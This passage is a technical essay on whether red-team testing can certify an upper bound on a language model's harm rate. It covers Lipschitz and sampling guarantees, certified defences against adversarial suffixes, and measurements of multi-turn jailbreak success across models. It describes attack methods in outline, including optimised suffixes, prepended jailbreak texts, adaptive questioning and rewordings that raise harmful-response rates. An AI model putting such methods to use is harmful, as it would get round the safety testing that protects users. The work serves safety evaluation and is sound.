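With a mismatch of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 and L = 2, one sample clears everything within a distance of 0.2 of it. Calculating the exact volume of many overlapping cleared regions is slow, so the program computes a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability.

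In tests on three systems, the average cleared share for records with no match was over 90% for a simulated car on a hill (two parameters), over 80% for an underwater vehicle (four parameters), and only about 60% for a model racing car (three parameters). When a match existed, finding it took orders of magnitude fewer samples than reaching a high cleared share.

Carpenter and colleagues call the cleared share "confidence", a term that is easy to misread. A confidence of 90% means that at least 90% of the parameter space contains no value that fits the record. The remaining 10% could still contain one, so 90% is not the probability that the record is inconsistent with the model.

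A red team can use the same calculation, since each reading below a threshold t clears a radius of (t − f(x))/L. Unlike a fraction of cells, the volume v that remains uncleared does limit the worst case. Suppose there are d settings, each from 0 to 1, with distance again the largest difference in any one setting:

1. Take any uncleared input x, and let s be its distance to the nearest cleared one.
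2. Every input closer to x than s is also uncleared. Even if x is in a corner of the space, these inputs fill a volume of at least sᵈ.
3. So sᵈ is at most v, and s is at most v^(1/d).
4. By the Lipschitz condition, f(x) ≤ t + L · v^(1/d).

If the uncleared region is a cube in one corner, f can reach this value there without contradicting any test. The table uses t = 0.10 and L = 1.

| Settings | Ceiling on f with 5% of the volume uncleared | Uncleared volume that gives a ceiling of 0.20 |
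|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.00000001% |

With ten settings, a team that has cleared 95% of the space can't exclude an input that produces harm 84% of the time.

In Certificate-Guided Pruning, the leftover region is the active set, which is meant to contain the worst input no matter how much it shrinks. Shihab is the first author of both this preprint and the one on archive coverage, so they aren't independent support for each other. The impossibility result hardly needs independent support because anyone can check its three steps, but no other group has yet confirmed the reward-model experiments.

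## What smoothness could hold over the space of prompts?

On a dial, the distance between two inputs is obvious. Between two prompts it is not, and the ceiling of tested risk plus L · r means nothing until someone chooses one. A useful distance has to meet two demands:

- Prompts that are close together must have similar harm rates, with a known L.
- A feasible number of tests must leave a small covering radius r.

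Either demand is easy to meet alone. Suppose any two different prompts are at distance 1. Then L = 1 is valid for every model, because no harm rate can change by more than 1. But r stays at 1, and the ceiling is useless, until the team has tested every prompt. Now suppose that prompts on the same topic are 0.001 apart. One test per topic brings r to 0.001. But if two prompts on one topic have harm rates of 0 and 0.9, L must be at least 900, so L · r is at least 0.9.

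The ideal distance would be the difference in harm rates, |f(x) − f(y)|. L = 1 would then always be valid, and five tests with rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would put every prompt within 0.1 of a tested one. But computing this distance requires knowing f at the untested prompt, so a practical distance has to predict differences in risk before anyone runs the model.

### Counting token edits

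The simplest candidate distance between two prompts of the same length is the number of positions at which their tokens differ. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 tokens. About 5 × 10¹¹ of these are within two substitutions of a given prompt, since there are 190 ways to choose two positions and 49,999² ways to choose their new tokens, and the prompts with one substitution or none add almost nothing. One test covers at most that many prompts, so covering the space to a radius of 2 takes at least 2 × 10⁸² tests.

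A larger radius needs fewer tests but a smaller L. The third column of this table gives the L that keeps L · r at 0.1. Any two prompts are at most 20 substitutions apart, so with that L, f could vary by at most 20 · L over the whole space, which the last column gives.

| Radius in substitutions | Tests needed, at least | L per substitution | Largest possible difference in f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁸² | 0.05 | 1.00 |
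| 5 | 2 × 10⁶⁶ | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0067 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 2,500 | 0.0053 | 0.11 |

Only the last row requires a feasible number of tests, and its bound comes almost entirely from the assumption about L. If L really were 0.0053, a single test would already show that no prompt is more than 0.11 worse than the tested one. The other 2,499 tests would lower that figure to 0.10 at best.

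Such a small L is also implausible. If a harmful prompt succeeds 90% of the time and three substitutions turn it into an innocent question, L is at least 0.3. The ceiling is then at least 0.3 above the highest reading unless the team tests every prompt.

### What small changes do to real models

Recent measurements suggest that risk can change sharply over short distances. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixes the first words of a model's reply and measures how often the rest is harmful. On Olmo-3-7B, changing only punctuation and whitespace in that opening raised the harmful-response rate on unsafe prompts from 0.2% to 42.4%. These rates are averages over 200 prompts, so, sampling error aside, the rate for at least one prompt rose by at least 42 percentage points. If the two openings are k token edits apart, L must be at least 0.42/k. However, Olmo-3-7B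 is a base model, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse, and many services don't let users write the start of the reply.

Rewording also matters in models with that training. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B answered about 2% of 647 requests in one wording and 53% of the same requests in another. A request counted as answered if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Like a top-1 rate, this measure can exaggerate the change in f.

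A request's grammatical form seems to affect whether it is refused, independently of its content. In *Mood Matters* (2026), the two forms that drew the most refusals on harmful requests (100% and 98%) also drew the most on harmless ones (25% and 30%).

All this counts against measuring distance by meaning. Suppose unrelated prompts are at distance 1 and paraphrases at 0.05. If f differs by 0.4 between two paraphrases, L is at least 8. To keep L · r at 0.1, the team needs a radius r of at most 0.0125. That is smaller than the distance between paraphrases, so each paraphrase needs its own test.

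### How well do embeddings predict the change?

A model turns a prompt into vectors, called embeddings or hidden states. The distance between two prompts' vectors might capture what the model responds to better than a count of tokens does. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested this on 100 queries with ten paraphrases each. They ran Llama-2-13b-chat on every version and scored the answers with a reward model that rates 19 qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The best-scoring version of a query could get twice the reward of the worst. For each query, they compared the drop in reward on the worst paraphrase with that paraphrase's distance from the original, measured halfway through the network.

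The rank correlation was 0.36. Fu and Barez treat embedding distance as a key indicator of bad paraphrases and use it to train models that are less sensitive to wording. This is reasonable for training, because a weak signal can still help on average. But a certificate needs a limit that holds for every pair of prompts, and this correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in rank.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) also finds that paraphrases that break a model's answer show a different pattern of distances than paraphrases that don't. But its comparison uses the embedding of the question together with the answer. A red team would have to run the model on the new paraphrase to get that answer, and the distance was supposed to make that run unnecessary.

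Why do prompts with the same meaning produce different outputs at all? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates that ask for the same thing, and ran them through 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of two versions of a prompt, then approximately

|change in log-probability of the next token| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

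Liu and Chu found that the hidden states of differently worded versions of the same question move apart through the layers of language models, whereas an image classifier brings pictures of the same kind of object together in its earlier layers. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between versions grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. When they forced the hidden states of two versions to be equal at one layer, sensitivity to the wording fell, which supports the idea that this spreading is a cause of the sensitivity.

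The formula can't certify anything, even though it looks like a Lipschitz bound, because it keeps only the first term of a Taylor expansion. The terms it leaves out are negligible only when h₀ and h₁ are very close, and there is no guarantee that they are negligible at a distance of 70.

Liu and Chu also compared how far different kinds of edit move the hidden state of Qwen1.5-4B. Typing errors in one to three words moved it furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms for one to three words. A reader would barely notice the typing errors, but they break words into different tokens. Distances in meaning, characters and hidden states therefore rank the same edits differently.

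Embeddings also do badly on the second demand. They often have thousands of coordinates, and even splitting the range of each of 1,000 coordinates in two gives about 10³⁰¹ cells. Real prompts occupy only a few of these cells, but a team would have to prove which ones before leaving out the rest.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A team with the model's parameters might still hope to compute L for the map from embeddings to outputs. The main obstacle is attention, the step where a Transformer combines information across tokens. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives each token the weighted average of the vectors.

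Take three tokens with one-number vectors t, R and −R, and leave out the learned matrices. The scores for the first token are t², tR and −tR, so its output is

( t · e^(t²) + R · e^(tR) − R · e^(−tR) ) / ( e^(t²) + e^(tR) + e^(−tR) )

At t = 0 all three weights are one third and the output is 0. The slope there is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no single L bounds the slope for every R. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

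The steepness comes from multiplying inputs by each other, because a large R makes the scores react strongly to a small change in t. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, does not cause it. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that the distance between two softmax outputs is at most half the distance between their inputs, and finds slopes of up to 0.4999 on GPT-2's attention scores.

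Real inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite, and most Transformers also rescale the vectors before each attention step, which limits R. A finite Lipschitz constant therefore exists, but *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* warns that it may be too large to be useful.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens of size at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention layer is at most C√n, where C depends on the weights and on R. In BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth of only about n^(1/4) on ordinary text. At that rate, a prompt 16 times as long would double the constant, whereas the bound allows it to quadruple. But they also constructed inputs on which the constant does grow like √n, and a certificate has to account for those inputs. For very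 long inputs, another bound applies that doesn't depend on n. It grows exponentially in R², and they show that it can't be improved much.

A tighter bound is available at a given input. The bound of Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, depends on how each token spreads its attention. If p₁ and p₂ are a token's two largest weights, its contribution is proportional to at most

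p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

This is 0.5 when two tokens share the attention equally, 0.02 when one token gets 99% and another gets the rest, and 0.01 when 100 tokens get equal shares. In the example with R = 10, the full bound is about 134, twice the actual slope. Yudin and colleagues tested the bound on vision models, where it was tighter than earlier bounds. But it limits the slope only at a single input. Certifying a cell would require the bound's largest value anywhere in that cell, and the attention weights can change completely from one prompt to the next.

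These results also cover one attention layer at a time, so the simplest bound for a whole network is again a product of per-layer bounds, which can be far too large. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method scales to large networks. It adds that researchers usually control the constant by changing the architecture instead.

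In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound on models with 145 million parameters by redesigning attention and limiting the weights throughout training. With a bound below 10, their model predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They could match the ordinary model only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, two inputs would have to be within 10⁻²⁶⁵ of each other to guarantee that the output changes by at most 0.1, and 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a difference smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵.

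The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number inside that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one, which suggests that the constrained model stays far from the worst case the bound allows. But a certificate can use only what the team can prove, and even a good bound would cover only one pass through the network.

### Generators and templates

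A third approach shrinks the space by using a generator to turn a short vector z of, say, three numbers into a prompt, and measures distance between the vectors. Covering a three-dimensional space is feasible, so this approach meets the second demand.

If the generator always produces the same prompt for the same z, the prompt stays fixed over a small region of z and then switches to another. The harm rate jumps at each switch between prompts that differ in risk, and no finite Lipschitz constant L is valid across a jump.

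Random generators avoid the jumps. Let p(x | z) be the probability of producing prompt x, and let h(z) be the average harm rate of the prompts produced at z. Moving from z to z′ shifts some probability from certain prompts to others. Because every harm rate lies between 0 and 1, shifting a share s of the probability can change the average by at most s:

|h(z) − h(z′)| ≤ ½ · Σ |p(x | z) − p(x | z′)|

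The right-hand side depends only on the generator, which the red team owns, so the team can derive a valid L without knowing the internals of the model under test. For example, if moving z by 0.1 never shifts more than 3% of the probability, h never changes by more than 0.03 over that distance. If z is the inverse temperature of a language model that writes the prompts, the earlier argument about temperature again gives L = R√n/4, where n is now the maximum prompt length.

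As with Gaussian smoothing, the certificate applies to an average, which a rare but very harmful prompt barely changes. The certificate doesn't cover prompts that the generator never produces.

Templates with a few numeric settings have the same limit. The number of examples in a prompt, or of sentences before the request, also changes in whole steps, so a team with few enough combinations could test them all without needing L. But the certificate would cover only that template. Liu and Chu found that in nine of their 11 models, the choice of template accounted for much more of the variation in next-token scores than the choice of question. Their tasks were ordinary questions, not attacks, but the result suggests that changing the template, which the certificate does not cover, can matter more than the changes it covers.

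### Certificates around one prompt

Some guarantees cover only the neighbourhood of one given prompt rather than the whole space. SmoothLLM, a defence introduced by Robey and colleagues in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on every copy and follows the majority. It targets attacks that append an optimised suffix to a request, since such suffixes tend to fail when some of their characters change.

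Its original certificate assumes that the suffix fails whenever k or more of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked this on two models with 7 billion parameters. The attacks' success rate fell exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not drop to zero. One fitted curve for Llama2 is

0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that, once k or more characters of the suffix have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε.

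Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. Let k = 8 and ε = 0.05.

1. On average, 10 of the 24 changes fall in the suffix. At least 8 do so with probability 86%.
2. In that case the attack fails with probability at least 95%, so each copy is harmless with probability at least 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.82.
3. If the defence runs ten copies, at least five of them are harmless with probability at least 99.6%.

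The arithmetic is sound, but ε is hard to justify. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many attacks, while the assumption has to hold for the particular suffix. An average of 5% could mean that one suffix in 20 survives every change. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for such a suffix, but the certificate assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes.

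Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, need no assumption about the attack. They certify a detector that scores a prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Their system makes many copies of the prompt, masks each token in each copy with probability β, runs the detector on the copies, and flags the prompt if the average score reaches a threshold τ. Suppose the average score for a known harmful prompt is p, and an attacker replaces d of its tokens to lower the score.

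1. With probability β^d, the noise masks all d of those positions. The noisy copies of the two prompts are then identical, so the detector gives them the same scores.
2. The remaining copies of the original prompt have total probability 1 − β^d, so they contributed at most that much to p.
3. In the worst case, the detector gives the corresponding copies of the changed prompt a score of zero. The new average p′ therefore satisfies

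p′ ≥ p − (1 − β^d)

Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem. Among detectors whose average score is p at the known prompt, they look for the one with the lowest average at the changed prompt. That detector gives high scores first to copies that only the known prompt can produce, and to copies that both prompts can produce only if it needs them to reach p. Such a detector could exist, so no method can prove a higher lower bound from p alone. A similar calculation covers noise that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them.

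With β = 0.1 and p = 0.999, the bound on p′ is 0.099 for one changed token, 0.009 for two and zero for three, so a threshold of 0.5 would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues use τ = 0.000046, so the system flags a prompt even if the detector flags only one noisy copy in 20,000. At this threshold, with random replacement, a detector built on GPT-4o keeps flagging harmful requests after an average of 2.02 substitutions. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average number of substitutions tolerated fell to zero for the configurations they checked.

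A radius of two tokens is close to the largest that this distance allows. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens of each request an editor could change before its harmful meaning might disappear, and the average was 2.12. A larger radius would include harmless prompts, which a good detector shouldn't flag. Chen and colleagues conclude that token distance is a poor fit for the meaning of language.

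The certificate also covers the detector, not the model's answers. Chen and colleagues describe how to apply the same bound to the answers, but expect doing so to remain difficult in practice.

A team could not collect enough of these local certificates to cover the space. For prompts of 20 tokens, a million certificates with a radius of two substitutions cover at most 5 × 10¹⁷ of the 10⁹⁴ prompts, and a full cover needs the same 2 × 10⁸² centres as before. The certificates also cluster around known attacks, so a new kind of attack falls outside them. Each certificate took a million noisy copies to compute and holds with 99% confidence separately. For 50 prompts together, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence that all the certificates are correct. This is easy to fix, because raising the confidence for each prompt to 99.98% restores 99% for the whole set.

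### Weaker assumptions

If no useful L exists for a space, the team may be able to defend something weaker. Hölder continuity lets f be steeper over short distances:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · d(x, y)^a, with a between 0 and 1

The Needle benchmark, which equals 1 − √d at distance d from its peak, has no valid Lipschitz constant but satisfies this condition with C = 1 and a = ½. The function d^a is itself a valid distance, because (s + t)^a is at most s^a + t^a, and f is Lipschitz under it. All the earlier algorithms and proofs therefore still work, and the ceiling becomes the highest reading plus C · r^a.

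The weaker condition requires a finer cover. To keep C · r^a at 0.1 with C = 1 and a = ½, r must be 0.01, whereas a Lipschitz function with L = 1 allows r = 0.1. Covering three settings between 0 and 1 then takes 125,000 exact tests instead of 125. The weaker condition hardly helps for token edits, because different prompts are at least one edit apart. If a single edit can change f by 0.9, then C is at least 0.9, and the ceiling is too high at any radius of one or more.

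Another possibility is that f jumps, but only at boundaries the team knows. A system might send long prompts to a different model, or switch to another filter for some languages. Within each piece, f is Lipschitz. A test then limits f only in its own piece, and the ceiling is the highest value, over all pieces, of

highest reading in the piece + L · (covering radius within the piece)

The five readings on the dial are 2%, 5%, 11%, 8% and 3%, with L = 0.5. If the system changes filters at x = 0.6, the reading of 8% at 0.7 no longer limits f just below 0.6, so the envelope there rises to 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.16. Allowing this jump raises the ceiling for the whole dial only from 14.5% to 16%. Each further boundary creates another piece that needs tests, and a piece without any has a ceiling of 1. The method fails if the team doesn't know where the boundaries are, because a narrow spike could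 again fit between two tests.

One-sided bounds can be much more powerful. A ceiling only requires a limit on how much f can rise on the way from a tested input to an untested one, and how fast it can fall doesn't matter. If the team can show that moving from x to y raises the harm rate by at most c(x, y), then every reading gives

f(y) ≤ f(x) + c(x, y)

even if the return journey could change f by far more. The earlier condition that f falls slowly around one of its maximisers is one-sided too.

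The best case is a setting that can only raise the risk as it increases. Suppose an operator blocks every output whose score from a filter exceeds t. Raising t lets more outputs through and blocks none that passed before, so the rate of harmful outputs that reach users can't fall. A well-measured rate at the highest permitted t is therefore an upper bound for every lower t, and no L is needed. A limit on response length works the same way if the judge applies a rule whose violation no later text can undo, such as "contains no leaked email address".

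Each setting of this kind removes a dimension from the search. In the earlier example of a flat harm rate, covering ten settings took 39 billion runs for an error certificate of 0.2. If the team can show that increasing seven of the settings only ever raises the risk, it can fix those at their maximum and cover the other three with 125 cells, which takes about 213,000 runs.

Wording rarely has such an order. On the imaginary dial, the harm rate rose to 11% halfway along and then fell. A team that assumed more fiction always means more risk would have tested only the far end, where the last reading was 3%, and missed the worst setting.

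## What can be guaranteed without a smoothness assumption?

So far, every ceiling on f at untested inputs has needed a limit on how much f can change between inputs. A team that can't justify such a limit can instead draw its tests at random from a stated distribution D of inputs, such as a service's past traffic. The results support guarantees about D as a whole, however sharply f varies, but not about every input in it.

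### What a clean sample proves

Suppose each test draws a fresh input from D and runs the model on it once. Let p be the probability that a test produces harm, which is the average of f over D.

1. The probability that n independent tests are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. Let u be the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%. Then (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
3. If p is higher than u, a clean result has a probability below 5%. A team that claims "p is at most u" whenever all n tests are harmless therefore makes a false claim at most 5% of the time.

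For large n, u is about 3/n, so 3,000 tests give a u of about 0.1%. The number of settings or tokens doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 clean tests give the same limit for one dial as for the space of all prompts.

A 0.1% limit on the failure probability can still allow a lot of harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure probability by the expected number of queries. At ten million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 harmful outputs a day.

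The limit is also consistent with an input that fails every time. If a prompt has f = 1 but makes up only one in 10,000 draws, it adds 0.01 percentage points to p, and 3,000 tests miss it 74% of the time. An attacker who finds that prompt can trigger the failure on every attempt.

The guarantee therefore no longer applies when inputs come from a different distribution, but a weaker limit may hold. If no input becomes more than κ times as likely as it was under D, the new failure rate is at most κ · u, so κ = 10 raises the limit from 0.1% to 1%. If a share s of the traffic is new and the rest still follows D, the failure rate is at most u + s. If an attacker always sends one prompt that D produces once in a billion draws, κ is 10⁹ and κ · u is far above 100%, so the limit is uninformative.

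### How extreme is the riskiest input drawn?

Random sampling also gives a guarantee about extremes. Rank all inputs by f and consider the riskiest share q of the distribution. The probability that n draws all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With n = 3,000 and q = 0.1%, this probability is 5%, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of the distribution is riskier than the riskiest input drawn. Like the covered fraction of a grid, this guarantee limits how many inputs are worse but not how much worse they are.

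This argument assumes that the team knows f at every input it draws, but a single run per input isn't enough to determine f. If every input fails 1% of the time, single runs look the same as they would if 1% of inputs always failed and the rest never did. A clean sample of single runs still supports a weaker guarantee. If p is at most 0.1%, then at most 0.2% of inputs can have a harm rate of 50% or more, because a larger share would push the average harm rate above 0.1%.

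With repeated runs, the team can add a confidence radius to the highest average. This needs no union bound, because only the interval for the drawn input with the highest true f has to hold, and the draw determines which input that is before any evaluation. With 100 runs per input, the one-sided 95% Hoeffding radius is 0.12. The two 5% error probabilities add up to 10%, so the team can be 90% confident that at most 0.1% of the distribution has a harm rate above the highest average plus 0.12. If all 300,000 runs are harmless, the exact binomial limit lowers this ceiling from 12% to 3%.

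### Random conversations

*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of guarantee to whole conversations. It uses 68 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, three language models write related but less harmful questions, and the researchers keep 100 of them. These questions are the nodes of a graph. An edge connects two questions if the similarity of their embeddings is between 0.4 and 0.8, so that connected questions are related but not near-copies.

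A test is a conversation of five questions without repeats. Wang and colleagues draw conversations in four ways:

- They pick questions at random, and put a jailbreak text in front of each with probability 20%.
- They follow a random path along the edges of the graph.
- They follow a path whose last question must be similar to the harmful request.
- They adapt to the model. After an answer, the next question is more likely to be closer to the harmful request, and after a refusal it is more likely to be further away.

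For each request and method, they sample 50 conversations, ask GPT-4o whether any reply reveals the harmful information, and compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. This table gives the median lower and upper limits, in per cent, over the 40 cybercrime requests.

| Model | Random with jailbreaks | Path | Path with harmful end | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
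| Mistral-Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 53.3–80.5 | 56.5–83.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 43.2–71.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 30.9–59.7 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 | 19.5–46.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a certified lower bound of over 70% for the worst model, is for DeepSeek-R1 in the first column. It corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. The same model's lower bound is only 47% for plain paths, so the figure depends on how conversations are drawn as well as on the model. Jailbreaks make DeepSeek-R1 look worse, while Claude Sonnet 4 does worst on two of the distributions without them. In the adaptive case, the distribution itself differs between models, because each model's refusals affect how its conversations continue.

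A valid lower limit of 72% also applies to the worst conversation the method can produce, because some conversation must be at least as harmful as the average one. The upper limit need not apply to the worst conversation. For chemical and biological requests, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval runs from 0.1% to 10.6% under all four distributions, but a skilled attacker could write questions that are not among the 100.

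Wang and colleagues write that an interval of 40% to 60% implies that at least 40% of the possible question sequences can trigger harm. This holds if every sequence is equally likely. Under the other distributions, the 40% is a share of the total probability, and a few likely sequences could account for it.

*Lumos* (2025) turns this approach into a programming language. A user writes a program that draws independent samples, and the language computes the interval. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) instead builds a bound for the whole conversation from bounds on its turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least 95%, the simple bound for 20 turns is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To improve on this, the paper assumes that conversations move between a limited number of "modes" in embedding space, so it again relies on structure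 that a user would have to justify.

### Certifying a region by sampling

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the question of whether random sampling can find the worst input in a region, rather than just a bad one. Its method takes a simple explanation of a model's decision at one input, such as a linear formula, and looks for the largest cube around that input in which the explanation stays accurate. The program tests the explanation at random inputs in a cube. If all of them pass, it tries a larger cube, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one.

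The same reasoning works for harm. Let s be the share of the region where f is within ε of its maximum. The probability that Q uniform draws all miss this part is (1 − s)^Q, which is at most e^(−Qs). The highest f among the draws is therefore within ε of the true maximum with probability at least

1 − e^(−Qs)

The bound is informative only if s is not much smaller than 1/Q. With 1,000 draws, it is 99.995% when s is 1% but only 0.1% when s is one in a million.

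A Lipschitz constant L would give a lower bound on s. Every input within ε/L of the worst one is within ε of the maximum, and in the sup norm these inputs fill at least (ε/L)^d of a unit cube. For ten settings and ε/L = 0.1, that guarantees only that s is at least 10⁻¹⁰, and 95% confidence would take 30 billion draws. Sampling avoids this exponential growth in draws only when the near-worst region is much larger than smoothness alone guarantees.

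Without L, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate s by fitting a curve to the sampled values. The true extreme is unknown, so they substitute either the most extreme value found or the pass threshold. They note that the first choice is somewhat optimistic. The second is conservative if the region passes, but the certificate was supposed to establish whether it does. Neither estimate accounts for a spike that the samples missed.

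They also give a version that needs no estimate of s. If g is the gap between the two most extreme values found, then for very large samples the most extreme one is within ε of the true extreme with probability

(1 + g/ε)^(−k), with k = d/2

For g = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this is 83% with two settings and 16% with 20. The choice k = d/2 fits a rounded peak, where the near-worst region shrinks like ε^(d/2). A pointed peak would need k = d, which lowers the 83% to 69%. This calculation replaces L with an assumption about the shape of f near its maximum.

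In tests on artificial functions with up to 10,000 dimensions, the program usually came close to the correct cube. But with ten dimensions and 10,000 queries, one of its three sampling strategies returned an average half-width of 0.117 over ten runs, when the correct value was 0.1, so at least one run certified a cube that was too large.

### Estimating very small failure rates

A sufficiently small average failure rate would bound the worst case. Input x contributes D(x) · f(x) to the average p, where D(x) is the probability of drawing it, so

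f(x) ≤ p / D(x)

If D produces an input once in a billion draws, a team needs to show that p is at most 10⁻¹⁰ to guarantee that f is at most 0.1 at that input. This would take 30 billion clean tests with ordinary sampling.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that need less computation. They used Transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions that draw each token independently. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's top choice for the next token. They chose targets for which this event had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, as measured with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. Each method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times.

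One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under D gets a weight of 1/1,000. The other family uses the model's internal activations. Its main method splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method can give a positive estimate without finding any input that causes the event, but the two parts may not be independent in real activations.

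Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best and that both families beat ordinary sampling. But many estimates were exactly zero, which their measure of error can't handle, so they adjusted the estimates before scoring the methods. The adjustment used a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while the recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. A probability of 10⁻⁶ can be split into six steps that each have a probability of 10%. Their method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from target to target. It draws activations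 from a fitted distribution, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. When their scoring penalised underestimates heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

Newer work estimates f(x) itself, the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, then reweights those answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) changes the model's weights for the same purpose and describes the main danger, which it calls under-coverage.

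Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in a million, and the altered model gives the first kind 10% of the time but the second only once in a billion. A sample of 1,000 answers will contain about 100 of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will be close to one in a million, half the true rate, and repeating the experiment will give similar results. The method is still correct on average, because about one sample in a million contains an answer of the second kind, and that answer's large weight raises the estimate to about 1. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead samples from the original model and shifts its budget towards promising partial responses as the model writes.

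### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a test to the riskiest one in a much larger deployment. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which increases with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
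3. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1/n. Converting the score there back to a probability gives Q(n).

A straight line on this plot means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) = 10⁻⁴ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻³. The exponent then shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase, so the forecasts are 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.69), or 2%, for 100,000.

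In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 powers of ten.

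Extreme-value theory gives some support for the straight line, which is expected if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the theory's three families. But Jones and colleagues justify the line by analogy with the scaling laws of model training and by how well it fits, not by a proof. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight up to the deployment size and that the test set includes the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. It reports that these assumptions can fail even on natural prompts, where the highest scores in deployment lay above the fitted line.

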